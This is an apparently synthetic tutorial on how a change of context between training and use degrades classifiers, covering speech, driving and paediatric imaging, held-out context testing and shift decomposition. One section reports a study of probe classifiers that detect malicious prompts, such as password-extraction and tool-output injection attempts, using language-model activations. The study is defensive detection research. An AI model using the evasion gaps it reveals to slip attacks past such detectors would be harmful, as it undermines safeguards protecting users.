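# Correcting classifiers for a change of context between training and use

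## What a context is and how a change of context misleads a classifier

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest X-ray "enlarged heart" or "normal heart", or identify a short stretch of sound as one of eleven vowels. It works from features, the measurements that describe a case, such as the strength of the sound at different pitches. A training algorithm derives the rule from features to class from training data, a collection of examples that someone has already labelled with the correct class. The developers then run the finished classifier on test data, further examples with known classes that were not used in training, and report the share it classifies correctly as its accuracy.

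That figure is a good forecast of accuracy in use only if the cases in use resemble the test data. Developers often shuffle one collection and split it into training and test data, so both parts come from the same people, machines and months. The classifier is then used on other people or in another season. The context of an example, also called its "domain" or "environment", is the set of circumstances behind it, such as who was speaking, what the weather was like, how old the patient was or which hospital took the picture. A context variable is a recorded quantity that describes those circumstances, such as the air temperature or the patient's age band. A classifier that does well in the contexts of its training data can do much worse in others, often because the same measurement indicates a different class there.

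### A new speaker, new weather, a younger patient

People sound different when they pronounce the same vowel, and the difference is most obvious between men and women. In *Robust Classification with Context-Sensitive Features* (1993), Peter Turney trained vowel classifiers on recordings of four men and four women and tested them on seven other people. The eleven vowels stayed the same and only the voices were new, as happens with almost any speech product when a customer first uses it.

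However, *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026), a study of speech recognition for people with speech impairments, reports a larger difference in error between familiar and new sentences than between familiar and new speakers. For speakers absent from the training data, the character error rate was 2.58% on sentences that appeared in the training data and 6.42% on those that did not. A developer who tested only on new people reading new sentences could easily have attributed all the added error to the voices.

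In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors (classifiers that also locate the object in the picture) only on clear daytime street scenes from cameras in cars. YOLO11m, which did best on clear days, scored 0.68 in those conditions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in rain, 0.52 in snow and 0.32 at night.

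The night figure needs some care because the bad-weather pictures come from a different dataset, so more than the weather may have changed, although the fog result suggests that switching datasets did little harm by itself. The score also gives equal weight to four kinds of object, and the night pictures contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks. On cars, of which there were 2,000, the same detector's score fell from 0.83 to 0.65, which is a serious loss but not a halving.

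A change in patient age can mislead a classifier because anatomy changes with age. A child's heart is larger relative to the chest than an adult's, so a proportion that counts as enlarged in an adult can be normal in an infant. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts on four collections of mostly adult X-rays, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children up to the age of ten. The classifiers wrongly flagged hearts as enlarged more often in younger children, whichever collection they were trained on. All the children's X-rays came from one hospital, so a change of hospital cannot explain the trend across ages. Matching the contrast of the images did not remove the trend.

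The same problem occurs with other organs. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied adult-trained imaging software to children, and 18 of them reported a loss of performance. Software that found 68–100% of lung nodules in adults found 26–68% in children.

### The thermometer

A single feature is enough to show how a change of context misleads a classifier. In *The Management of Context-Sensitive Features* (1996), Turney imagines using an oral thermometer to tell sick people from healthy ones. Some readings come from people who have just had a good night's sleep, and others from people who have just exercised hard. Turney gives no temperatures, so the numbers below are invented.

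Suppose that body temperature at rest averages 36.6 °C in healthy people and 37.8 °C in sick people, and follows a bell curve in each group with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. A classifier trained on people at rest puts its threshold halfway, at 37.2 °C, and labels everyone above it sick. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the classifier correctly labels 97.7% of healthy people and 97.7% of sick people.

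Now suppose exercise raises everyone's temperature by 1.2 degrees. Healthy people then average 37.8 after exercise, the same as sick people at rest, and sick people average 39.0. With the threshold still at 37.2, the classifier catches almost all of the sick but also labels 97.7% of the healthy as sick. If half the people are sick, its accuracy is about 51%, roughly the same as a coin toss. The illness is as easy to detect as before, because the sick are still 1.2 degrees warmer than the healthy, but the threshold is too low for people who have exercised.

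Subtracting 1.2 from the reading of anyone who has exercised brings accuracy back to 97.7%. Raising the threshold to 38.4 for those people is equivalent. Either correction requires knowing who has exercised and how much exercise raises the reading.

A developer might hope to get by without either, by collecting readings from rested and exercised people and training on the whole lot. The result is a pooled model, one model trained on the data of all contexts together with no information about which example came from where. Papers usually call it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation, and it is the standard baseline in this research. With equal numbers of rested and exercised people, half of each group sick, it goes like this:

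| Group | Average reading | Right with threshold 37.2 | Right with threshold 37.8 | Right after subtracting 1.2 from exercisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, rested | 36.6 | 97.7% | almost 100% | 97.7% |
| Sick, rested | 37.8 | 97.7% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Healthy, exercised | 37.8 | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Sick, exercised | 39.0 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 97.7% |
| All | | 74.4% | 75.0% | 97.7% |

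No rule that uses temperature alone can exceed 75% accuracy. A reading of 37.8 is as likely to come from a healthy person who has exercised as from a sick person who has not, and moving the threshold between 37.2 and 38.4 only shifts errors from one group to the other. More training data of the same kind would not help. A context-aware model, which uses both the input and information about its context, can reach 97.7% accuracy.

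In this example, exercise alone gives no clue to illness, since half of the people who exercised are sick and so are half of those who rested. Turney calls temperature a primary feature because it helps even when used alone. Exercise is a contextual feature because it helps only in combination with another feature, and combining it with temperature adds almost 23 percentage points.

The correction works well in this example partly because exercise shifts the readings without making them more variable. If exercise also doubled the standard deviation to 0.6, the best threshold for exercisers would still be 38.4, but it would be right only 84% of the time, and knowing who had exercised could not remove the remaining errors. Real changes of context often both shift the readings and spread them out. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested a detector that gives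 each candidate object a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. A threshold set on clear days to miss no more than 20% of objects missed 28–36% at night. Setting a separate threshold for each condition, without changing the detector, brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image at night. Darkness had evidently lowered the scores of real objects and also made them overlap more with the scores of spurious ones, and a new threshold cannot reduce that overlap.

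### Five ways to use the context

Katz, Gately and Collins (1990) gave the first list of remedies in *Robust Classifiers Without Robust Features*. They built a two-stage neural network to recognise targets in infrared and television images, with "global variables" to describe how the features change from one image to the next. Turney credits them with listing four strategies for using such information, but points out that they tried only one and did not address testing in contexts different from those of the training data.

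In *Exploiting Context When Learning to Classify* (1993), Turney named the four, added a fifth, and ran that kind of test. One task was to diagnose aircraft engine faults in warm weather after training in cool weather, and the reverse; the other was to classify the vowels of new speakers. The longer version of the paper added a third task, predicting the prognosis of hepatitis patients, with age as the context. Accuracy rose in all three tasks, but Turney split the hepatitis data at random, so only the engine and vowel tasks involved contexts absent from training.

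The five strategies, each with its thermometer version, are:

- Contextual normalisation adjusts each feature for what is usual in its context before classification (subtract 1.2 from an exerciser's reading).
- Contextual expansion adds the context variable to the inputs as one more feature (supply the temperature and a yes or no for exercise).
- Contextual classifier selection uses the context to choose among specialised classifiers (one threshold at 37.2, another at 38.4).
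- Contextual classification adjustment classifies from the primary features first and then revises the result in the light of the context (demand stronger evidence of fever from an exerciser).
- Contextual weighting gives more weight to the features that are more useful in a given context (after exercise, rely less on the temperature and more on the cough).

On the thermometer problem, the first three methods can all produce the same pair of thresholds. Adjustment can do so only if the first stage passes on a graded score, because nearly every exerciser is classified as "sick" and that label alone leaves nothing to adjust. Weighting has no effect unless there is a second feature. With a hundred features and a few dozen contexts, the five methods differ much more, and the choice between them depends in practice on how much data there is for each context.

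### Other names for the same problem

A search for "context" will miss most later work on this problem. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained that each author had chosen a different name for the same basic idea, such as "concept drift", "changing environments" or "fracture points". They recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and classes in training and in testing. "Distribution shift" is now also a common name, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a change in the data between training and deployment. Usage is still inconsistent. The survey applies "concept shift" to classes that first appear after training, while Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserved the term for a changed relation between inputs and classes.

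Another branch is "domain generalisation", the attempt to do well in a new context from which no labelled data are available. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, trace it to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on sorting blood cells in flow cytometry data. Blanchard's method used information about the context, namely the overall distribution of the new inputs, but most later work predicted from the input alone. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to the benchmarks, which came mainly from computer vision, where a single classifier can do well in every context because a dog has the same label in a photograph and in a painting. Where the right answer for the same input varies with the context, as it does for a temperature of 37.8, they argue for using the recorded description of the context in the prediction again, which is close to Turney's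 position in 1993.

### The order of work

The first step in correcting a classifier is to measure its accuracy with a held-out context test, which uses only contexts that supplied no training data. Without this test, the problem may go unnoticed, because testing another thousand rested people would still have given 97.7% accuracy. If accuracy falls, the next step is to find the cause, since a faulty thermometer, a wave of flu and a crowd of joggers can all spoil the results, and each needs a different correction. After that, it makes sense to ask whether a recorded context variable can help, as exercise does here. Adding an irrelevant variable, as shoe size presumably is, would only give the training algorithm more noise to fit.

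If a variable can help, the next step is to choose a method. The options are normalising or weighting the features, giving the context to the classifier, training a model for each context, or adjusting the predictions where some contexts simply contain more sick people than others. If nobody recorded the context, it may be possible to infer it from the data. A rival approach removes context information from the model so that it relies only on relations that hold in every training context. With temperature as the only feature, such a model would have very little left to rely on, but the approach is more attractive when there are many features. Whichever correction does best still needs checking in use, because a figure like 1.2 degrees holds only while people exercise about as hard as they did when someone measured it.

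## Testing a classifier on contexts it has not seen

### Why a random split hides the loss

A random split puts the same contexts in both the training and test data. In the vowel data, fifteen people each pronounced eleven vowels six times, which makes 990 recordings, and Turney kept every recording of seven people for testing. If Turney had instead picked the same number of test recordings at random, then for about 98% of them the training data would have included another recording of the same person pronouncing the same vowel. A classifier could then do well by matching each test recording to that other recording, which would not help with a new speaker. Splitting X-rays at random causes the same problem, because pictures from one hospital share a scanner and a way of positioning patients, and one patient may supply several of them.

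Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this can inflate a classifier's score. Simple linear classifiers used the internal activations of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to detect malicious prompts, meaning requests for harmful content and attempts to trick or hijack the model. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets. Fomin first ran ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together and tests on each fifth in turn, then left out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.996 with shuffled data and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets also overestimated performance on unseen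 datasets, giving an AUC of 0.997.

The accuracies for single datasets differ more. On mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, accuracy was 99.5% when the training data included other mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it did not. On jayavibhav, which is half malicious and half harmless, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on safeguard it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures in each pair come from different samples of the dataset, which could explain the small difference on safeguard but probably not a gap of 20 points.

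Part of the explanation may be that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A second classifier, given the same activations, identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time. However, accuracy also fell on the datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, and when Fomin disabled the suspicious features found in one version of the classifier, its score barely changed.

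Measuring how much the new inputs differ from the old ones is a poor substitute for a labelled test. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained classifiers for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July 2020. Each classifier gave a set of candidate classes that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The pandemic affected all eight tasks at once, but the share of cases where the set contained the right class fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77 on another. Standard detectors found a distribution shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the shift was almost unrelated to the size of this fall.

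### Holding out whole contexts

To design a held-out context test, developers first list the contexts in which they expect the classifier to be used, then choose which kind of context to hold out. Holding out patients is enough if a hospital will use the classifier on its own future patients, but if other hospitals will use it, whole hospitals have to be held out of the training data. When two things will change at once, such as the speaker and the sentences, it is useful to hold out each separately as well as both together.

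All the examples from a held-out context then go on the same side of the split. When there are only a handful of contexts, developers can leave out each in turn, as Fomin did. This requires one training run per context, which takes minutes with a linear classifier but may be infeasible with a large network.

Tuning requires a third group of contexts, separate from those used for training and testing. Developers normally try several settings, such as the length of training or the strength of a correction, and keep the best. If they choose by the score on the test contexts, the final figure is the best of several tries and will be too high. If they choose by the score on shuffled data from the training contexts, they may favour settings that work well only on familiar speakers or hospitals. In a comparison of four language models, Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its accuracy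 on the held-out datasets, so the held-out scores of 0.829 to 0.920 are, if anything, too high.

A test report should give the average result over contexts, the result for each context, and the worst result. Across 17 held-out datasets (Fomin merged two of the 18), the average accuracy with one language model was 80.6%, but accuracy was 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and 99.6% on a large set of everyday questions. The average would not help a company whose users send requests like those in HarmBench. Results for one model also do not carry over to another. The classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks hidden in the output of software tools when it used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, but none when it used those of Qwen-3.5-2B.

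Researchers had long tested classifiers on real changes of context, in tasks such as sentiment analysis and land cover mapping, but mostly with small datasets. Many later papers used artificial changes, such as recolouring handwritten digits or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with real changes into a benchmark, a public collection with fixed splits and scores. In its wildlife dataset, the photographs for training, tuning and testing come from different cameras. The main score for satellite images is accuracy in the worst region, and for product reviews it is the tenth-percentile accuracy across reviewers.

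One dataset consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and half of the patches contain tumour. A standard network classified 93.2% of patches correctly when they came from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% when they came from another hospital. In another dataset, the task is to find the heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Accuracy was 49.6% in countries absent from the training data, against 63.3% for a network trained with some examples from those countries.

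Those scores come from the standard networks of about 2020 and don't represent the present state of tumour detection or wheat counting. The testing method has dated less, and Fomin's 2026 version applies it to prompts. Koh and colleagues also chose datasets where the loss was large. They left out others they had examined, including object recognition for driving in different places and Yelp reviews by different users, because a real change of context did little harm there. The benchmark therefore illustrates how large a loss can be but doesn't measure how common such losses are.

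### Counting contexts, not examples

Suppose a classifier gets 60% of the 462 vowel recordings from the seven new speakers right. The recordings are not independent, because a speaker with an unusual voice is likely to cause many errors. If they were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 462), or 2.3 percentage points. If the accuracies for the seven speakers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 10/√7, or 3.8 points, about what 168 independent recordings would give. A 95% interval for the accuracy on new speakers in general is therefore 60% plus or minus about 9 points, rather than the 4.5 points found by assuming independence.

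More recordings of the same people help very little. Each of the seven speakers supplied 66 recordings. With that many, chance alone makes a speaker's score vary by about 6 points, which accounts for some of the spread of 10 points. Ten times as many recordings from the same seven people would reduce the naive standard error to 0.7 points, but the real standard error only to about 3.1. Four times as many people, with 66 recordings each, would reduce the real standard error to 1.9.

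The tumour dataset in WILDS is an extreme case. Its 455,954 patches come from five hospitals, but the test patches all come from one. They are enough to establish the accuracy at that hospital but provide no basis for estimating how accuracy varies from one new hospital to the next. Koh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 6.4 points for the 70.3% accuracy, but it measures variation between repeated training runs tested on the same hospital. The review by Laborie and colleagues of adult-trained software used on children calls for similar caution, because its 20 studies drew on only 16 groups of children.

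A classifier's score in its worst context is low partly by chance, because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If all seven speakers were equally easy to classify and each supplied 66 recordings, the lowest score would still be about 8 points below the average. Before rebuilding a classifier to improve its worst score, it is worth collecting more data from that context to see whether the score stays low.

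### How large the losses are now

In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) tested 12 openly available speech recognition systems on accented English. To make sure the speakers were new to the systems, they commissioned 128.6 hours of role-played calls from 156 people with 14 English accents. They published none of the recordings before the test, so the recordings are unlikely to have been in anyone's training data. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words wrong, missing or added as a percentage of the words spoken.

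The average error rate across the systems was 7.1% for General American speakers, 14.1% for Scottish speakers and 14.8% for Singaporean speakers. The best system made fewer errors on every accent, but its rate also more than doubled, from 5.0% for General American to 10.9% for Singaporean. With 10 to 16 speakers per accent, one or two difficult voices could shift these figures noticeably. We can also only presume that the systems do worse on accents that are rare in their training data, because many developers do not fully disclose what they used. Australian speakers had the lowest average error rate, 6.2%, which does not fit this presumption very well.

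Speech recognition works much worse on impaired speech. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on 732 utterances by eight people with dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speaking. For the two people with mild dysarthria, the leading services got about 1–2% of words wrong. For the four with severe dysarthria, every service got more than 51% wrong. The study included no speakers without dysarthria, so the closest baseline is the mild group, which has only two people.

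For driving, the five clear-day detectors of Mahin and colleagues show how consistent the pattern is across designs. The training set had 12,424 images, and the tests in bad conditions used 3,134. All five detectors did worst at night:

| Condition | Share of the clear-day score lost, across five detectors |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% |
| Snow | 16–24% |
| Rain | 19–35% |
| Night | 50–63% |

Buses and trucks were scarce at night, but the night images contained 829 people, and the best clear-day detector's score on people fell from 0.64 to 0.42. The results also give a reason not to rank classifiers by the share of accuracy they keep. The detector Faster R-CNN kept the largest share, an average of 80% over the four conditions, while YOLO11m kept 75%. Yet YOLO11m had the higher average score in bad conditions, 0.51 against 0.45, because it started from a higher score.

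In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) took eight image networks, six of them "foundation models" already trained on very large collections. They trained each one further on 11,894 chest X-rays of adults, using three methods that changed different amounts of the network. The task was to recognise pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumours, other diseases or no finding. All 24 combinations of network and method did worse on children than on adults, by at least 10 points of AUC. The best result on children was 0.798, from a network that scored 0.924 on adults. One combination fell from 0.807 to 0.392, which is worse than guessing.

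The adult scores were a poor guide to choosing a network. With the lightest form of training, BiomedCLIP scored only slightly higher than DINOv2 on adults (0.854 versus 0.834), but much higher on children (0.750 versus 0.572).

Not all of this loss is due to age. The children's X-rays come from a different dataset with its own equipment and labelling method. An adult training image counted as diseased if any of three radiologists said so, while a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Some of the diseases were also rare among the children, which makes the scores for those diseases unreliable. Laborie and colleagues found the largest losses in children aged two and under, so a single score for all children may not show which ages are most affected.

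### A harder context or a badly served one

Low accuracy in a new context can result from the training data or from the difficulty of the context itself. Night pictures contain less information than daytime ones, so even a detector trained entirely at night might miss a pedestrian in a dark coat. Training a second model on the new context and testing both models there separates the two causes. Let A be the accuracy of the original model in its familiar contexts, C its accuracy in the new one, and B the accuracy of the second model in the new context. The total loss, A − C, is the sum of A − B, the loss because the new context is harder, and B − C, the loss because the original model is poorly suited to it.

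In the thermometer example where exercise also doubles the spread of the readings, the threshold for rested people is right 97.7% of the time at rest (A) and 57.9% of the time after exercise (C). The best threshold for readings after exercise is right 84.1% of the time (B). Of the loss of almost 40 points, about 14 come from the wider spread and 26 from the wrong threshold. Correcting for context can recover the 26 points. Recovering the other 14 would require a better instrument or another symptom, and a team that finds B barely above C should spend its money on those.

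The second model should ideally have as much training data as the first, but few people have that much from a new context. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced part of the original training data with examples from the new contexts, keeping the total about the same, and compared the two models on the same test images. They obtained the 63.3% for wheat this way. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, but both models were tested on the same fields, so density cannot explain the 13.7-point gap. The 93.2% for tumours was instead measured on patches from the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap could arise because the new slides are harder to read.

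*Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* (Modanwal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that outline liver tumours on children's CT scans. One was trained on scans of 56 children, and the other is a public model trained on adult liver tumours. Both were tested on scans of 48 other children and scored on how well their outlines overlapped with one agreed by three human annotators, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The child-trained model scored 0.86 and the adult-trained one 0.55, so a model could outline the tumours well from these scans, but the adult-trained one did not.

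However, the difference of 0.31 is not purely an effect of age. Hepatoblastoma is a cancer of early childhood, so the type of cancer changed along with the patients' age. The researchers also split the children at random, so scans from one hospital could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have favoured their own network.

The split is more even for children's speech. *KIRA* (2026), a study of a reading test for children, compared seven speech recognisers on 3,027 recordings. The best had a word error rate of 13.9% as supplied and 8.8% after further training on children's speech, so at least 5 of the 13.9 points were due to the original training. The remaining 8.8 may reflect the difficulty of the speech or a shortage of examples, and a comparison of this kind cannot separate the two. Similarly, according to *Deep learning segmentation of paediatric brain tumours using diffusion-weighted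 MRI*, it is unclear whether models do worse on children's brain tumours because the tumours look different or because there are fewer scans to train on. The performance of a model trained on a small amount of data from the new context is a lower bound on what is achievable there, and the best achievable performance may be much higher.

When there is too little data to train a second model, comparing the new group with a familiar group recorded under the same conditions can partly show whether errors come from the group or the conditions. The review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes two such comparisons. In one, four children aged three to five and two teachers wore microphones, and the word error rate was 15.0% for the children and 14.7% for the adults. In the other, which used cameras worn on the head in American homes, the rate was 30–37%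 for adults and 21–111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest. (The rate can exceed 100% because a system may add words that nobody said.) The homes were evidently hard places to record, since even the adults' error rate was about a third, but the recording conditions do not explain why the rate was so much higher for the youngest children. Training on toddlers may not be enough to fix that. The review also describes a model trained in stages on adults, older children and finally toddlers, which still got 60% of speech sounds wrong in home recordings of two toddlers.

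## Finding out why accuracy fell

A held-out context test measures how much accuracy a classifier loses, but doesn't identify the cause. Finding the cause requires some labelled examples from the new context, though usually far fewer than are needed to train a new classifier there.

### Three kinds of shift

Let X stand for the features of a case and Y for its class. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to factor it:

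P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of each class given the features, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of the features within each class. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Suppose pharmacists start screening people at rest and send on only those with a temperature between 37.0 and 37.4 °C. People with a reading of 37.3 are ill exactly as often as before, and the best threshold is still 37.2. Yet the thermometer's accuracy falls from 97.7% to about 78%, because only borderline cases remain.

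In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. During a wave of flu, more people are sick, but sick people have the same range of temperatures as usual. A visitor with a reading of 37.2 has a 50% chance of being sick when half of all visitors are sick, and a 90% chance when nine in ten are. In the second case, the best threshold drops to about 37.04.

In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, as when a reading of 37.8 points to illness at rest but not after exercise. (Exercise also changes P(X), since it raises everyone's reading. Real shifts are seldom pure.)

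A label shift can be mistaken for a concept shift because it also changes P(Y | X). The wave of flu, for example, changed the probability of illness given a reading of 37.2. To tell the two apart, a developer has to check whether the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), has stayed the same.

Identifying the kind of shift is worthwhile because some remedies take a good deal more work than others. Under label shift, correcting the class frequencies is enough, without retraining the classifier. Under covariate shift, the old labels are still valid, so the remedy is to collect more examples of the under-represented inputs or give the existing ones more weight. Neither remedy would help with the pharmacists' borderline cases, since the threshold is already the best one. Under concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong in the new context, and reweighting can't correct them.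 The classifier then needs information about the context, or new labelled examples from it.

The kind of shift can affect which model to choose. In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested TabPFN v2, a neural network for tables that was pre-trained on synthetic data. They recommend it for small, balanced tasks with covariate shift, but its performance dropped substantially under concept shift. For general use, they still prefer models built from decision trees.

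### Splitting a loss into parts

Suppose a classifier correctly diagnoses 95% of young patients and 80% of old ones. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 80% of patients are young, so accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%. At a second hospital, only 20% are young. If nothing else differed, accuracy there would be 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 80 = 83%. But the relation between symptoms and disease is also different in the second hospital's old patients, and the classifier is right on only 70% of them. Its actual accuracy there is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%.

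How the 17 lost points divide between the two changes depends on which change comes first. If the mix of patients changes first, it accounts for nine points and the changed relation for eight. If the relation changes first, while 80% of patients are still young, accuracy falls from 92% to 90%, and changing the mix then takes it to 75%. The relation now accounts for two points and the mix for 15.

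| Mix of patients | Accuracy with the old relation | Accuracy with the new relation | Loss from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% young | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Half young, half old | 87.5% | 82.5% | 5 points |
| 20% young | 83% | 75% | 8 points |

The changed relation lowers accuracy by ten points among old patients and has no effect among the young, so its share of the loss is ten points times the proportion of old patients in whichever patient mix is used as the reference. All three figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. The second hospital should use its own mix, because it wants to know how much accuracy it would gain by correcting for the changed relation among its own patients. It would gain eight points. If the same change reaches the first hospital's old patients, that hospital should expect to lose two points.

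Even if accuracy fell only because the mix of patients changed, the loss may be impossible to recover if older patients are harder to diagnose. Training a second model on older patients would help show whether they are.

### Reweighting the old data

Real cases have dozens of features instead of two age groups, so nobody can list every type of patient in a table. Importance weighting does the same calculation without one. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the training context, meaning how common inputs like x are there, and q(x) the density in the new context. Each training example gets the weight

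w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

If P(Y | X) is the same in both contexts, the average of w(x) × loss over the old context equals the average loss in the new one. In the hospital example, a young patient gets the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and an old patient gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The predicted accuracy at the second hospital is 0.8 × 0.25 × 95 + 0.2 × 4 × 80 = 83%, and calculating it requires no labels from that hospital. If a labelled test there then gives 75%, the change in the mix of inputs cannot explain the eight-point gap between the prediction and the result.

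A developer can also use the weights in training, so that a mistake on an old patient counts 16 times as much as one on a young patient. This helps if the model, such as a single threshold for everyone, is too simple to suit both groups and has to favour one. A flexible model with plenty of data may fit both groups anyway, and then the weights change little.

With many features, p and q are unknown, but their ratio is fairly easy to estimate. The developer mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs and trains a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell which context each came from. If this classifier gives an input x a probability π(x) of coming from the new context, the input's weight is π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

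Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. A thousand patients from the first hospital, 800 with a weight of 0.25 and 200 with a weight of 4, provide about as much information as 308 unweighted ones. If only ten of the thousand were old, each of those ten would have a weight of 80, and the effective sample size would be about 16. If none were old, calculating the weight of an old patient would require dividing by zero. The weighted average would then cover only the young and give a predicted accuracy of 95%, when the true figure is 75%.

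Lack of overlap is easy to miss when there are many features, because two contexts can have similar ranges on every feature and still share few combinations of values. If a domain classifier can almost always tell the contexts apart, they may overlap very little. For example, a classifier could usually tell Fomin's prompt datasets apart, so reweighting one to resemble another would probably put most of the total weight on a few prompts.

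### Comparing only where the contexts overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with both problems, the arbitrary reference mix and the missing overlap, by choosing a mix that the two contexts share. Their method, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), gives each input a shared density proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

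This is high where an input is common in both contexts and zero where either context lacks it. DISDE then goes from the old context to the new one in three steps:

1. Move from the old mix of inputs to the shared mix, keeping the old relation. A large loss here means that the new context has more of the cases that were already hard in training.
2. Keep the shared mix and switch to the new relation. A loss here is due to a change in P(Y | X).
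3. Move from the shared mix to the new mix, keeping the new relation. A large loss here means that the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

For the two hospitals, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.16 for the young and the same for the old, so the shared mix is half young and half old. Accuracy falls by 4.5, 5 and 7.5 points in the three steps.

DISDE again uses a domain classifier to estimate the terms. When the two samples are the same size, it weights each old example by π(x) and each new one by 1 − π(x). These weights never exceed 1, so a few patients cannot dominate the average, as they can with q/p. But DISDE needs labelled examples from both contexts, and its estimate for the changed relation applies only to inputs that both contexts contain.

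Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. They created three shifts with known causes, ran the decomposition, and then applied a suitable remedy:

| Training data and new context | Harder common cases | Changed relation | Rare or unseen cases | Remedy | Accuracy in the new context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out of the features | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points | Add education | 61% → 70% |
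| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points | Collect data from all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Mostly people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points | Reweight the old data | 69% → 80% |

The method identified the right kind of shift each time, and its standard errors were all about one point or less. Choosing between the two remedies for a changed mix, reweighting and collecting new data, is harder. In the last row, most of the loss falls under "rare or unseen cases", which would normally suggest collecting new data. But reweighting worked well there because the training data did contain some older people. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary. It is probably safer to add the terms together, then check directly whether the training data cover the new inputs.

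DISDE can also help explain why a correction failed. Using satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained by DANN, a method that is meant to make the network's internal features look alike in the old and new contexts. As intended, DANN reduced the two mix terms from a total of 7.4 points to 1.7. But the loss from a changed relation between those features and the classes rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total loss hardly changed.

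A developer can use the same procedure to look for label shift by conditioning on the class instead of the inputs. Trying both versions is sensible, because the usual one will count a pure change in class frequencies as a change in the relation between inputs and class.

### When the contexts hardly overlap

If one hospital treats only people under 40 and another only people over 60, there is no shared mix, so DISDE does not apply. The first hospital's data cannot show how a symptom relates to disease at age 70, so there is nothing to compare with the second hospital's data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that earlier theoretical measures of concept shift have the same defect, because where one context has no inputs, its P(Y | X) can take any value without contradicting the data.

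Their alternative compares nearby inputs instead of identical ones. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two collections of points so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. (A small extra term spreads each point over several partners and makes the solution unique.) The cost of the matching measures the covariate shift, and the average difference between the labels of matched points measures the concept shift. Chen and Xia then prove a bound:

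new error ≤ old error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

The factor a depends on how sharply the loss changes with the model's prediction and how fast that prediction changes with the input. The factor b depends on how sharply the loss changes with the label.

They applied this to a public contest on predicting the heat stability of enzymes, with 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. A network trained on 60 families had to predict stability for the other 120. The estimated bound was just above the actual error for most families, and the concept-shift term was large. They think this is why thousands of contestants struggled. On PACS, a set of pictures in styles such as photographs and cartoons, the bound followed the trend of the error but was much too high.

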